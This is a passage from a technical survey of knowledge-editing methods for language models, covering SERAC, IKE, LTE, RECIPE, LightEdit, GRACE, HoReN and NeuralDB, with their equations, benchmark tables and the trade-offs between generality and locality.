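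SERAC does not need the base model's weights or gradients, so one trained editor can serve several models. Mitchell and colleagues attached the same editor to T5 models of different sizes. On their QA test, success stayed above 0.99 and drawdown, the share of out-of-scope answers that change, stayed below 0.01.

### Training the two networks

The classifier and the counterfactual model learn separately from a set of practice edits. Each practice edit $z$ comes with an in-scope query $x_{in}$, its correct answer $y_{in}$ and an out-of-scope query $x_{out}$. The two losses, averaged over the practice edits, are

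$$\ell_g = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log g(z, x_{in}) + \log(1 - g(z, x_{out}))\big], \qquad \ell_h = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_h(y_{in} \mid z, x_{in})\big].$$

The first loss is low when the classifier scores in-scope queries near 1 and out-of-scope queries near 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2, respectively, give a loss of 0.33, while scores of 0.5 for both give 1.39. The second loss is low when the counterfactual model gives the right answer after receiving a relevant edit.

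Because the counterfactual model trains only on relevant edits, it never learns to ignore an irrelevant one. If it had answered the out-of-scope questions in QA-hard, the harder version of the QA test, it would have been right on 12.3% of the easy questions and 4.2% of the hard ones. So when the classifier wrongly sends it a query, the answer will usually be wrong.

### Why the order of edits cannot matter

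Adding an edit to SERAC appends a line of text to the cache and changes nothing else. The classifier scores each edit independently, so the order of the edits doesn't affect which one scores highest. A thousand edits made one at a time therefore produce the same system as a thousand made together, unless two edits tie for the highest score. MEMIT needed running totals and a special update rule to achieve this.

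The same property causes trouble when a later edit should replace an earlier one. If the cache contains both "Keir Starmer" and "Andy Burnham" as answers to the same question, the rule gives no priority to the newer entry. Someone has to delete the old entry or put dates in the text.

The number of edits can also matter even though their order does not. Suppose that an unrelated edit has a probability $p$ of scoring above 0.5 on a given query, and that these errors are independent. With $n$ edits in the cache, the chance of at least one false alarm is

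$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in ten thousand, the chance is 0.7% with 75 edits, 9.5% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. These figures are only a rough guide because real errors cluster around similar edits. Still, a classifier that works well on a small cache could fail on a large one.

### Ten edits on four tasks

Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC on QA, QA-hard and two further tasks. In the fact-checking task, an edit is a statement from a revised Wikipedia page, and a BERT model must use it to judge whether claims are true. For example, given the edit that Idaho had 50 coronavirus cases on 23 March 2020, the model should judge as true the claim that the state had fewer than 70 before 24 March.

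The other task, ConvSent, changes the sentiment a small chatbot expresses about a topic. One edit is "Topic: bananas Sentiment: negative". Many different replies can be correct, so the success score measures how strongly the model favours prewritten replies with the right sentiment and whether it stays on topic.

The table gives edit success followed by drawdown. Each test used ten simultaneous edits, except ConvSent, which used five because its longer texts needed more memory.

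| Task | Fine-tuning | MEND | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA | 0.572, 0.054 | 0.823, 0.187 | 0.986, 0.009 |
| QA-hard | 0.321, 0.109 | 0.478, 0.255 | 0.913, 0.028 |
| Fact-checking | 0.601, 0.002 | 0.598, 0.021 | 0.877, 0.051 |
| ConvSent | not applicable | 0.494, 2.149 | 0.991, 0 |

Drawdown on ConvSent can exceed 1 because it is a KL divergence rather than a share of answers. On fact-checking, fine-tuning and MEND did little better than chance, so their low drawdown is little evidence of good editing. SERAC was the only method whose edits worked on that task, though it changed 5.1% of the out-of-scope answers.

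When Mitchell and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous QA edits to 75, SERAC's success minus its drawdown hardly changed. MEND's drawdown exceeded its success, whether it had been trained on one edit at a time or on ten.

### Where SERAC's errors come from

SERAC's two networks do separate jobs, so Mitchell and colleagues could measure their errors separately. The table shows each network's accuracy as a percentage. The last column covers only in-scope queries, the ones the counterfactual model should answer.

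| Queries | Classifier | Counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| QA-hard, easy in-scope | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| QA-hard, hard in-scope | 85.5 | 98.7 |
| QA-hard, easy out-of-scope | 99.6 | |
| QA-hard, hard out-of-scope | 96.7 | |
| Fact-checking, in-scope | 90.9 | 87.5 |
| Fact-checking, easy out-of-scope | 99.3 | |
| Fact-checking, hard out-of-scope | 70.6 | |

On the hard in-scope questions of QA-hard, the classifier failed eleven times as often as the counterfactual model. Recognizing that a true-or-false question about a ship belongs to an edit is apparently harder than answering the question when given the edit. The worst result was in fact-checking, where the classifier wrongly applied an edit to 29.4% of hard out-of-scope claims. But on in-scope claims the counterfactual model made slightly more errors than the classifier, so better routing alone would not have solved that task.

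Reading the edit and the query together raised success on QA-hard from 0.921 to 0.983 and cut drawdown from 0.029 to 0.009. On fact-checking, it cut drawdown from 0.247 to 0.074. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a single vector may not capture the difference between 105,000 and 111,000 coronavirus deaths. A larger classifier had little effect.

Other researchers' results for SERAC vary widely, probably because its classifier depends heavily on its training data. SERAC failed completely in the 10,000-edit test by Liu and colleagues. Some papers instead test Defer, a simplified stand-in for SERAC.

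### IKE puts the edit in the prompt

SERAC's counterfactual model takes an edit as input but stores little other information. If the edit makes Burnham the UK prime minister, answering "Who is married to the UK prime minister?" also requires information about Burnham's family. A large base model is more likely to have stored this, which is a reason to give it the edit directly.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, did this with a method called IKE. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. IKE's examples show the model when to use a new fact and when to ignore it. Each one states a new fact, then gives a prompt and the right continuation. For the false fact that the composer Sylvano Bussotti plays jazz, when the true answer in CounterFact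 is opera, the three kinds of example are:

- Copy: the prompt is the same as in the new fact, and the answer is "jazz".
- Update: the prompt is a rewording, "Sylvano Bussotti performs", and the answer is still "jazz".
- Retain: the prompt is about someone else, "The genre played by Fritz Kreisler is", and the answer is the original one, "violin".

To make an edit, IKE encodes the new fact as a vector and finds the 32 most similar facts in a training set. It turns them into copy, update and retain examples in the ratio 1:3:4, then appends the new fact and the query. The base model then continues the text.

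Zheng and colleagues tested single CounterFact edits, scoring each by whether the new or the old answer was more probable. They considered ROME too resource-intensive to run on OPT-175B, a Meta model with 175 billion weights.

| Model and method | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Neighbourhood prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| GPT-J, new fact only | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
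| GPT-J, IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 90.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 |
| OPT-175B, unedited | 12.6 | 14.3 | 86.9 |
| OPT-175B, new fact only | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 |
| OPT-175B, IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 |

Stating the new fact was enough to change the answer, but it also changed answers about other subjects. IKE's examples prevented most of these unwanted changes. On GPT-J, IKE came close to ROME without changing the weights, and it did even better on the larger model.

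### What the examples contribute

Removing one kind of example at a time shows what each does. Without the retain examples, GPT-J's neighbourhood score fell from 77.0% to 11.5%. Without the update examples, its score on rewordings fell from 95.2% to 73.8%. Removing the copy examples made little difference. Picking examples at random also reduced the neighbourhood score, to 45.0%.

However, the neighbourhood score may overstate IKE's locality. In unedited GPT-J, the true answer to a neighbourhood prompt was on average 7.4 percentage points more probable than the false one. With IKE the gap was 35.2 points, so the prompt greatly strengthened the model's preference for answers that editing was supposed to leave alone. CounterFact's neighbours all share the edited fact's old answer, and IKE uses that answer when it searches for similar examples. Some retain examples may therefore contain the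 correct answer to the test prompt.

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether edits spill over to other facts about the same subject, which CounterFact does not test. They compared the new answer's probability for the edited relation with its average probability for other relations of that subject. For 24.1% of ROME's edits but only 1.7% of IKE's, the ratio fell below 1.1, meaning the model barely distinguished the relations.

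IKE can also keep old facts alongside new ones if the text gives dates. Zheng and colleagues inserted a series of dated facts, such as Tom Brady's American football teams in 2019 and 2020, and then asked about the oldest. The right answer kept 88.0% of the probability it had when the fact was first inserted with IKE, compared with 0.08% with ROME.

IKE's locality is weaker when the test compares answers with those of the unedited model. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that IKE scored 0.996 for reliability, 0.992 for generality and 0.641 for locality on ZsRE with Llama-2-7B. IKE puts the new fact and its examples in front of every query, including unrelated ones.

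Later researchers trained the retriever that picks the examples. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an edit about a location on which IKE failed, probably because some of its retain examples were about languages. The edit succeeded with a trained retriever, which chose only location examples. But *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a retriever that learned to discard every retain example because its training rewarded only successful edits. That paper's own method also rewards retention.

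### From one edit to thousands

As first tested, IKE handles one edit at a time. GPT-J accepts prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, and the 32 examples for a single fact take up much of that. Newer models accept far longer prompts, but with thousands of edits the model would still have to process all of them to answer any question.

To handle thousands of edits, IKE needs a retriever to find the few stored edits most similar to the query and a relevance test to decide whether any of them applies. The test is necessary because the retriever returns the nearest edits even when none is relevant. Zheng and colleagues proposed adding both but did not test the combination on a large set of edits.

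Some systems include only the retriever. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, one editor puts the four nearest edits in front of every query, whether or not they are relevant. VICE, described in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), is a method for models that also process images. It retrieves the most relevant edit, then checks the edit's scope before adding it to the prompt.

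With both additions, IKE closely resembles SERAC. The main difference is that IKE gives the edit to the base model instead of to a small model trained to use it.

### Can the base model follow an edit it reads?

Mitchell and colleagues tested almost this design in 2022. Their "retrieve-and-prompt" version kept SERAC's classifier but gave the retrieved edit to the base model. Success fell from 0.986 to 0.487 on QA, from 0.913 to 0.278 on QA-hard and from 0.877 to 0.627 on fact-checking. Since the classifier was the same, the base models must have failed to use the edits they received. The T5 model in the two QA tests had been fine-tuned to answer questions from memory, which may have taught it to disregard other text.

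Models trained to follow instructions do better, though not always well. In *Learning to Edit*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) put one edit before each question to LLaMA2-Chat-7B. Without special training, the model gave the new answer 75.0% of the time on average across four datasets, but locality was only 48.2%. Zheng and colleagues found that IKE's examples also worked on chat models. LLaMA-2 Chat scored 95.7% on rewordings and 83.7% on neighbourhood prompts, slightly better than GPT-J on both.

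Instruction training is not essential, since GPT-J had none and still followed 99.7% of edits under the lenient probability test. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) used a stricter test in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, also without instruction training, up to five retrieved edits and an instruction to use them. After 1,000 ZsRE edits, reliability was 90.2% and generality was 92.2%, but locality was only 46.0%.

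In *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found almost no benefit from putting the plain text of retrieved edits in front of queries to LLaMA-2-7B. Reliability after 1,000 edits was 27.4%, compared with 27.3% for the unedited model. They concluded that plain text cannot make a model comply with an edit. But such a small effect is hard to reconcile with the other results, and it may be due to how they retrieved or formatted the text.

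The poor 2022 result seems to reflect the models of the time. Newer models usually follow an edit included in their input, but without a relevance test, the edit also affects unrelated answers.

### LTE, RECIPE and LightEdit

Three later methods address this weakness in different ways. LTE trains the model itself to judge relevance. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on 60,000 examples that pair edits with in-scope and out-of-scope questions. Each question appears both with and without the edit in front of it, so the model learns when the edit should change its answer. In half of the examples with edits, the prompt contains only the exact edit. The rest add one or two similar but irrelevant edits to prepare the model for retrieval mistakes. After training, LTE retrieves the three nearest edits for each query and relies on the model to ignore any that are irrelevant.

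On LLaMA2-Chat-7B, LTE succeeded on 99.9% of single edits, with a locality of 80.6%. Training without the out-of-scope examples reduced locality to 65.5%. After 1,000 sequential edits, success was 99.6% and locality was 78.7%.

LTE was also much better than SERAC at applying an edit to related questions. In one example, the edit is that Harrison Ford won the I. I. Rabi Prize, and the question is which award Melissa Mathison's spouse won. LTE's model used the fact that Mathison was married to Ford and answered correctly, whereas SERAC's answered that the passage did not specify the award.

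Jiang and colleagues also tested SERAC and LTE on ConvSent, which resembles none of LTE's training data. SERAC's success fell from 62.8% with one edit to 50.1% with 1,000, and LTE's fell from 85.3% to 79.7%. The accuracy of LTE's retriever also fell from 88.3% to 82.3% as the memory grew. This fits the concern that a larger cache makes the right edit harder to find.

LTE's fine-tuning changes the weights once, before any edits, and later tests showed that this damaged the model's general abilities. RECIPE does not change the model's weights. A trained encoder turns each edit into three vectors the size of word embeddings and puts them in front of the query like three extra words. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder so that these vectors make the model give the new answer to the edited question and its rewordings but leave its answers to unrelated questions unchanged.

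RECIPE also replaces the fixed threshold with one that depends on the query. It learns an extra vector, the Knowledge Sentinel, which competes with the stored edits. If $q$ is the query's vector, $r_j$ the vector of the best-matching edit and $r_\Theta$ the sentinel's, RECIPE uses the edit only if

$$q^\top r_j > q^\top r_\Theta.$$

Suppose that two queries both score 5 against their best edit, but the first scores 3 against the sentinel and the second scores 6. RECIPE applies the edit only to the first query, whereas a fixed threshold would treat both the same way. The sentinel is trained to score higher than every stored edit that is irrelevant to the query. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a fixed threshold, generality after 1,000 edits fell from 92.3% to 86.6% and locality from 95.4% to 88.6%, averaged over three datasets.

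RECIPE declined slowly on LLaMA-2-7B. Its ZsRE reliability was 99.4% after one edit, 96.3% after 1,000 and 93.8% after 10,000, when LTE's was 88.8%.

LightEdit, which Jung and colleagues published in April 2026, returns to storing edits as plain text and using a fixed threshold of 0.5. It retrieves five edits, and a classifier processes each one together with the query, as in SERAC's more accurate version. Because the classifier processes only five edits, this step needs no more compute as the memory grows. If no edit passes the threshold, the unedited model answers.

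If an edit does pass, LightEdit also makes the old answer less likely. For each candidate $w$ for the first token of the answer, it compares the probability given the edit and the query with the probability given only the subject $s$ and relation $r$:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log p(w \mid \text{edit}, q) - 0.2\,\log p(w \mid s, r).$$

Jung and colleagues write the second term only for the old answer's first token. But subtracting it works as a penalty only if each candidate has its own term, as in contrastive decoding, which inspired their method. If "Keir" has a probability of 0.5 with the edit and 0.9 without it, and "Andy" has 0.4 and 0.001, their scores are −0.67 and 0.47. The model therefore starts its answer with "Andy", even though "Keir" is still more probable with the edit.

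Jung and colleagues compared the three methods after 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B. The RIPE dataset tests whether an edit carries over to related facts. The table gives reliability, generality and locality.

| Editor | ZsRE | CounterFact | RIPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTE | 97.7, 71.3, 69.0 | 97.5, 85.6, 79.5 | 99.6, 86.3, 83.5 |
| RECIPE | 92.3, 91.6, 97.5 | 88.9, 80.0, 61.1 | 56.8, 50.5, 56.8 |
| LightEdit | 95.4, 94.8, 99.7 | 99.7, 81.4, 97.8 | 98.5, 96.3, 99.8 |

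Most of LightEdit's advantage comes from the relevance test. Removing it reduced ZsRE locality from 99.7% to 46.1%, while removing the penalty on the old answer reduced reliability from 95.4% to 89.8%. Increasing the number of edits from 1,000 to 5,000 changed each of the three ZsRE scores by no more than one percentage point.

The comparison favours LightEdit somewhat, because its classifier was trained on examples from all three datasets. RECIPE's scores on RIPE were also far below the 95.6%, 85.5% and 92.4% that Chen and colleagues reported with LLaMA-2. Jung and colleagues attribute RECIPE's weakness to training that suits only particular datasets, though the different model may also have contributed. On UniEdit, which was not used to train LightEdit's classifier, LightEdit averaged 91.7% over the three scores and SERAC 89.0%, a much smaller lead.

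LightEdit's classifier was right on every ZsRE test item but only 83.3% of CounterFact items. LightEdit's generality was also lowest on CounterFact, so the classifier probably failed to recognise some reworded questions. Hard cases of scope still seem to be the main source of error four years after SERAC.

### Is this editing or retrieval?

The old fact is still in the model's weights after any of these methods is applied, so one can object that none of them really edits the model. SERAC is still an editor by the definition that Mitchell and colleagues use, under which an edit succeeds if the right outputs change and the others do not. Researchers also disagree on how to label these methods. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) counts IKE, LTE and RECIPE as retrieval-based editing but describes SERAC as involving no retrieval, even though SERAC looks up the best-matching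 edit for every query.

Anyone who copies the base model without its text memory gets the old facts back, so such a memory is unsuitable for removing private information from weights that others can download. Even with IKE's prompt in place, the old answer lost more than half of its probability in only 50.5% of cases, compared with 99.3% for ROME. But keeping the old knowledge is an advantage when a fact was true in its time, such as Starmer's term as prime minister.

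Editors that change weights have to compete with retrieval if the aim is a system that gives current answers. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these editors with SCR, a simple method that selects relevant stored facts and adds them to the prompt. The models wrote freely, and another model judged their answers. After sequential ZsRE edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers, SCR scored 90% for both reliability and generality. AlphaEdit, the best of the weight editors, scored 46% and 35%. SCR's locality was 15.5%, the same as the unedited model's, while AlphaEdit's was 8%.

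Ren and colleagues also found that a reasoning model with edited weights could produce the right next token and then return to the outdated fact as it reasoned. They present SCR as a point of reference rather than a direct competitor because it adds time to every query, which a weight edit does not.

Storing edits as text could also be combined with changing the model's weights. Mitchell and colleagues suggested periodically training a copy of the base model to imitate the whole SERAC system, then emptying the cache. This would move the edits into the weights and stop the cache from growing without limit. They did not test the idea, and the training could bring back the interference between edits that SERAC avoids.

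## Storing edits as activations: GRACE and later codebooks

SERAC and IKE store edits as text, so a model has to process the relevant edit as input to produce an answer. A codebook of activations avoids this step by storing two vectors for each edit, one that steers the network to the new answer and another that identifies when to use it. The best-known editor of this kind is GRACE, which Hartvigsen and colleagues designed for long sequences of edits. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and needs only the failed prompt and the right answer, whereas MEMIT also needs a sample of old knowledge and SERAC needs practice edits.

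### How GRACE stores and applies an edit

GRACE wraps one layer of the model, which the user chooses. In GPT-2 XL, Hartvigsen and colleagues picked a feed-forward layer in the 36th of the 48 blocks. Each codebook entry has three parts:

- The key is the vector that enters the wrapped layer when the model processes the edited prompt.
- The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output.
- The radius is the distance from the key within which the value applies.

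When a query arrives, GRACE takes the vector $h$ that enters the layer and finds the nearest key $k_i$. With $v_i$ for that key's value, $\epsilon_i$ for its radius and $f$ for the original layer, the output is

$$\begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \|h - k_i\| < \epsilon_i \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad i = \arg\min_j \|h - k_j\|.$$

In models that generate text one token at a time, GRACE reads $h$ at the last prompt token and replaces the output only at that token.

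GRACE finds each value by gradient descent. It starts from a random vector, runs the prompt with that vector in place of the layer's output, and measures the probability the model assigns to the new answer. It then adjusts only the vector to raise that probability. Hartvigsen and colleagues used up to 100 steps per edit and an unusually high learning rate of 1.0, because GRACE can influence the model only through this vector.

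### Expanding and splitting the radii

Each new entry starts with the same radius, $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$. When someone reports an error, GRACE measures the distance $d$ from the failed prompt to the nearest key, whose radius is $\epsilon_i$. If $d$ is greater than $\epsilon_i + \epsilon_{\text{init}}$, the two regions would not overlap, so GRACE adds a new entry. Otherwise it compares the new answer with the one stored for that key. If they are the same, it expands the existing radius by $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$ and adds no entry. If they differ, it adds a new entry and sets both radii to $d/2$ to split the space between the keys.

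Suppose that $\epsilon_{\text{init}} = 1$ and that the vectors have only two numbers:

1. The first edit changes the answer to "Who is the UK prime minister?" to "Andy Burnham". Its key is $(0, 0)$ and its radius is 1.
2. "Who leads the British government?" produces the vector $(1.2, 0.9)$, at a distance of 1.5. This is outside the radius, so the model still answers "Keir Starmer". When a user corrects it, GRACE expands the radius to 2, because the answer is the same and 1.5 is less than $1 + 1$.
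3. "Who was the UK prime minister in 2025?" produces $(0, 1.6)$. This is now inside the radius, so the model wrongly answers "Andy Burnham". When a user corrects this too, GRACE adds an entry for "Keir Starmer" and sets both radii to 0.8.

The second question is now outside both regions, 1.5 from the first key and 1.39 from the other, so the model again answers it with "Keir Starmer". A split can therefore undo an earlier expansion.

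The published rule, taken literally, also fails when the same fact is edited twice. Suppose one edit sets the answer to "Who is the UK prime minister?" to "Keir Starmer" and a later edit sets it to "Andy Burnham". The prompts are identical, so their keys are too, and half the distance between them is zero. No query can be closer than zero, so neither entry ever applies. A practical version of GRACE would have to overwrite the old value.

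### Experiments on T5, BERT and GPT-2 XL

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three tasks. The T5 scores measure word overlap with the right answer, the BERT scores are accuracies, and the GPT-2 XL scores are perplexities, where lower is better.

| | T5 | BERT | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 60 million | 110 million | 1.5 billion |
| Task | Answer ZsRE questions | Sort US Supreme Court cases by topic | Correct false sentences in biographies |
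| Edits | 1,000 | 381 | 1,392 |
| Keys | 137 | 252 | 1,341 |
| Editing data, before and after | 0.31, 0.96 | 0.55, 0.82 | 132.7, 7.1 |
| Original test data, before and after | 0.72, 0.69 | 0.99, 0.81 | 15.98, 15.84 |

T5 and GPT-2 XL kept nearly all of their original performance, but BERT lost 18 points even though its weights had not changed. Some older cases must have fallen within the radius of an edit. The edits came from a later period with different labelling rules, so an edited case could lie close to an older one that needed a different label.

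The number of keys depends mainly on how often answers repeat. The T5 edits were 200 questions in five wordings each, and one key could serve all five wordings of a question such as "Which architect designed Queen Victoria Building?". Nearly every corrected sentence in the biographies was unique, so GPT-2 XL needed almost one key per edit.

The T5 score of 0.96 doesn't measure generality, because all five wordings were among the edits. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested generality separately on 1,000 questions, each worded ten ways. They used half the wordings as edits and kept the rest for testing.

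### The trade-off in the initial radius

The initial radius largely determines how well GRACE generalises. With a radius of 0.1, the codebook for 1,000 T5 edits grew to 547 entries, and 60% of the held-out wordings fell within the radius of some key. The model also kept its original knowledge well. Larger initial radii, up to 3.0 in the main comparison, produced smaller codebooks and better answers to the held-out wordings, but lowered scores on the original test data.

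The choice of layer matters too. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that edits to blocks 2 and 4 of T5 generalised well, but edits to block 6 with a small radius did not carry over to new wordings at all. They suggest that a layer is easier to edit if it places questions with the same meaning close together.

### Why GRACE misses rewordings

GRACE did much worse at generality in a larger model that writes text token by token. When Wang and colleagues edited LLaMA-2-7B, GRACE's generality on ZsRE fell from the unedited model's 0.36 to 0.16 after ten edits and 0.08 by the end.

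One likely cause is that GRACE takes its key from the last token. In T5's encoder, every position can attend to the whole question, but in LLaMA the last token's state is used to predict the next token, so it depends heavily on how the prompt ends. "Who is the UK prime minister?" and "The prime minister of the UK is" ask for the same fact, but one ends in a question mark and the other in "is". Their vectors can be so far apart that the second prompt falls outside the first one's radius. A larger radius might include it, but could also include unrelated questions that end the same way.

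Generality fell to 0.08 as edits accumulated, which suggests that rewordings increasingly landed within the radius of the wrong edit. If they had simply missed every key, the unedited model would have answered them, and the score should have stayed near 0.36. Locality may have stayed at 1.00 because ZsRE questions resemble each other more than they resemble the Natural Questions prompts in the locality test.

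Wang and colleagues attribute low generality to the codebook, which they say memorises queries without understanding them. But two later editing methods keep the codebook and reach a generality of about 0.9 by changing how they read and match the keys.

### How HoReN changes the matching

*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) argues that an activation's direction identifies the fact, while its length varies with the wording. Suppose that an edit's key is $(3, 4)$, a rewording produces $(6, 8)$ and an unrelated prompt produces $(0, 5)$. The rewording points in the same direction as the key but is 5 away from it, while the unrelated prompt is only 3.2 away, so any radius around the key that includes the rewording also includes the unrelated prompt. Cosine similarity, which ignores length, is 1 for the rewording and 0.8 for the unrelated prompt, so a threshold of 0.85 separates them.

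HoReN processes a query in four steps:

1. It averages the vectors that enter the wrapped layer over the last 60% of the prompt's tokens (50% for one model) and scales the result to length 1. This gives the query vector $q$.
2. It compares $q$ with all the stored keys, the rows of a matrix $K$, and gives the most similar keys the highest weights: $p = \text{softmax}(20\,qK^\top)$.
3. It takes the weighted average of the keys, $pK$, scales it to length 1 to get $\bar q$, and moves the query slightly towards it by replacing $q$ with $0.9q + 0.1\bar q$, again scaled to length 1.
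4. It finds the key with the highest cosine similarity to the new $q$ and applies that edit if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

The third step comes from Hopfield networks, which model memory by pulling a noisy input towards a stored pattern. For example, suppose the keys are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the query is $(0.83, 0.56)$. The first key gets over 99% of the weight, and the step raises the query's similarity to it from 0.83 to 0.86. The edit now applies because the similarity is above 0.85, the threshold Fang and colleagues chose for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

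HoReN adds its value to the layer's output instead of replacing it. It also uses one threshold for all entries, so it has no radii to expand or split. If a new edit matches an old entry with a different answer, HoReN adds a new entry and keeps the old one. Fang and colleagues leave conflicts between old and new facts to future work.

### What the refinement adds

Fang and colleagues changed the matching rule in stages and measured the effect after 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B.

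| Matching rule | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, as in GRACE | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Cosine similarity after one refinement step | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

All three versions averaged the last 60% of the tokens, so reading more than the last token is not enough by itself to fix GRACE. The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to GRACE, because Fang and colleagues chose HoReN's threshold separately for each model but ran GRACE with a default initial radius of 1. GRACE's locality was 1.00, so a larger radius might have improved its generality with little loss of locality.

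The large gain from the refinement step is harder to interpret. Mixing nine parts of one unit vector with one part of another can rotate the first by at most 6.4 degrees, so a rewording whose original similarity is below about 0.79 will still fall below the 0.85 threshold. Most of the rise from 0.33 to 0.93 would have to come from rewordings that were just under the threshold, and a slightly lower threshold might have caught many of them too. Fang and colleagues kept the threshold fixed, so their test does not separate the effect of refinement from that of a lower threshold.

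Repeating the step has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. Locality was about 0.95 with two steps, 0.6 with four and 0.07 with eight or more, because the extra steps also pulled unrelated queries towards stored edits. Fang and colleagues proved that the standard Hopfield update, if repeated indefinitely, always settles at a point among the stored keys. HoReN therefore uses a single step.

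Choosing how many tokens to average involves a similar trade-off. With 30% or less of the prompt, generality was between 0.47 and 0.67 after 1,000 edits. With 80% or more, locality fell to between 0.74 and 0.84.

### HoReN on three datasets

HoReN's ZsRE scores measure token match without teacher forcing, so an early wrong token can cause later errors. The evaluator still cuts each answer off at the length of the target.

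By this measure, HoReN kept reliability above 0.99 and generality above 0.91 through 50,000 sequential ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B. Locality fell from 0.99 after 1,000 edits to 0.96 after 10,000 and 0.89 after 50,000. As with SERAC's cache, more entries give an unrelated query more chances to match one by mistake.

HoReN did less well on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, where its generality was 0.66 after 10,000 edits. This model splits its feed-forward layers into several specialised networks, so Fang and colleagues attached the codebook to an attention layer instead.

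WikiBigEdit is a harder test of locality because its out-of-scope questions are about the same subjects as the edits. After 3,000 WikiBigEdit edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, HoReN's reliability was 0.99, but its generality was 0.75 and its locality 0.63. After 2,000 ZsRE edits, generality had been 0.94 and locality 0.98. Fang and colleagues attribute the drop to WikiBigEdit's more complicated prompts, which often mention several people or dates. The out-of-scope questions probably also contribute, since sharing a subject with an edit makes them more likely to match its key.

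The new answers in the UnKE dataset are whole passages, so Fang and colleagues measured how closely the model's text resembled the target. They compared HoReN with an editor, also called UnKE, that other researchers had built for this dataset. The table lists HoReN first and gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edits | Edited questions | Rewordings | Questions about single facts in the passage |
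|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55, 0.43 | 0.45, 0.44 | 0.42, 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.43, 0.41 | 0.37, 0.39 | 0.36, 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.38, 0.21 | 0.34, 0.20 | 0.33, 0.14 |

HoReN was clearly better only after 500 edits, mainly because the other editor had deteriorated. HoReN's score on the edited questions also fell, from 0.55 to 0.38. Its entries do not overwrite one another, so the drop may have come from retrieving the wrong passage for some questions or from harder passages in the larger sets.

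### NeuralDB and 100,000 facts

Fei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralDB*, arrived at a codebook by studying editors that change the weights. They showed that the weight changes of MEMIT and AlphaEdit can both take the form $\Delta = RK_1^\top S$. Here $K_1$ and $R$ hold the keys and residuals of the edited facts, as in MEMIT's equation, and $S$ is a matrix that depends on the method. For a query with key $k$, the edited layer returns

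$$(W + \Delta)k = Wk + R\omega, \qquad \omega = K_1^\top S k.$$

The vector $\omega$ contains one number per edit, which sets how much of that edit's residual to add. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, Fei and colleagues examined these numbers on prompts about edited facts. The number for the matching edit was high, close to 1 with AlphaEdit, and the others were close to zero. The edited weights therefore already worked roughly like a lookup table. But over many edits, small errors in the other numbers can add up.

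NeuralDB replaces the weight change with an actual lookup. It finds the stored key $k_j$ with the highest cosine similarity to $k$ and returns

$$v = \begin{cases} Wk + r_j & \text{if } \cos(k, k_j) > \gamma \\ Wk & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $r_j$ is the residual for that edit and $\gamma$ is a threshold, usually 0.65.

Like MEMIT, NeuralDB reads its key at the last token of the subject's name. A reworded prompt usually still contains the name, so its key stays similar even if the prompt ends differently. This probably explains much of NeuralDB's advantage over GRACE in generality, although Fei and colleagues did not test GRACE.

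They stored up to 100,000 facts from ZsRE's training set for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, with the last column measured against the true answers.

| Facts | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 96.9 | 91.4 | 35.1 |
| 50,000 | 96.1 | 90.7 | 35.2 |
| 100,000 | 95.5 | 90.2 | 35.1 |

The unedited model scored 31.9% on unrelated prompts. NeuralDB scored 31.8% in the main experiment, which also used 10,000 ZsRE facts. The difference between NeuralDB's scores in the two experiments probably comes from the choice of questions, so it does not show that NeuralDB improved the model.

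The threshold $\gamma$ involves the same kind of trade-off as GRACE's radius. Fei and colleagues varied it with 10,000 CounterFact edits, scoring each prompt by which of two answers was more probable.

| Threshold | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Neighbourhood prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 99.1 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| 0.65 | 99.2 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.2 | 74.1 | 86.2 |

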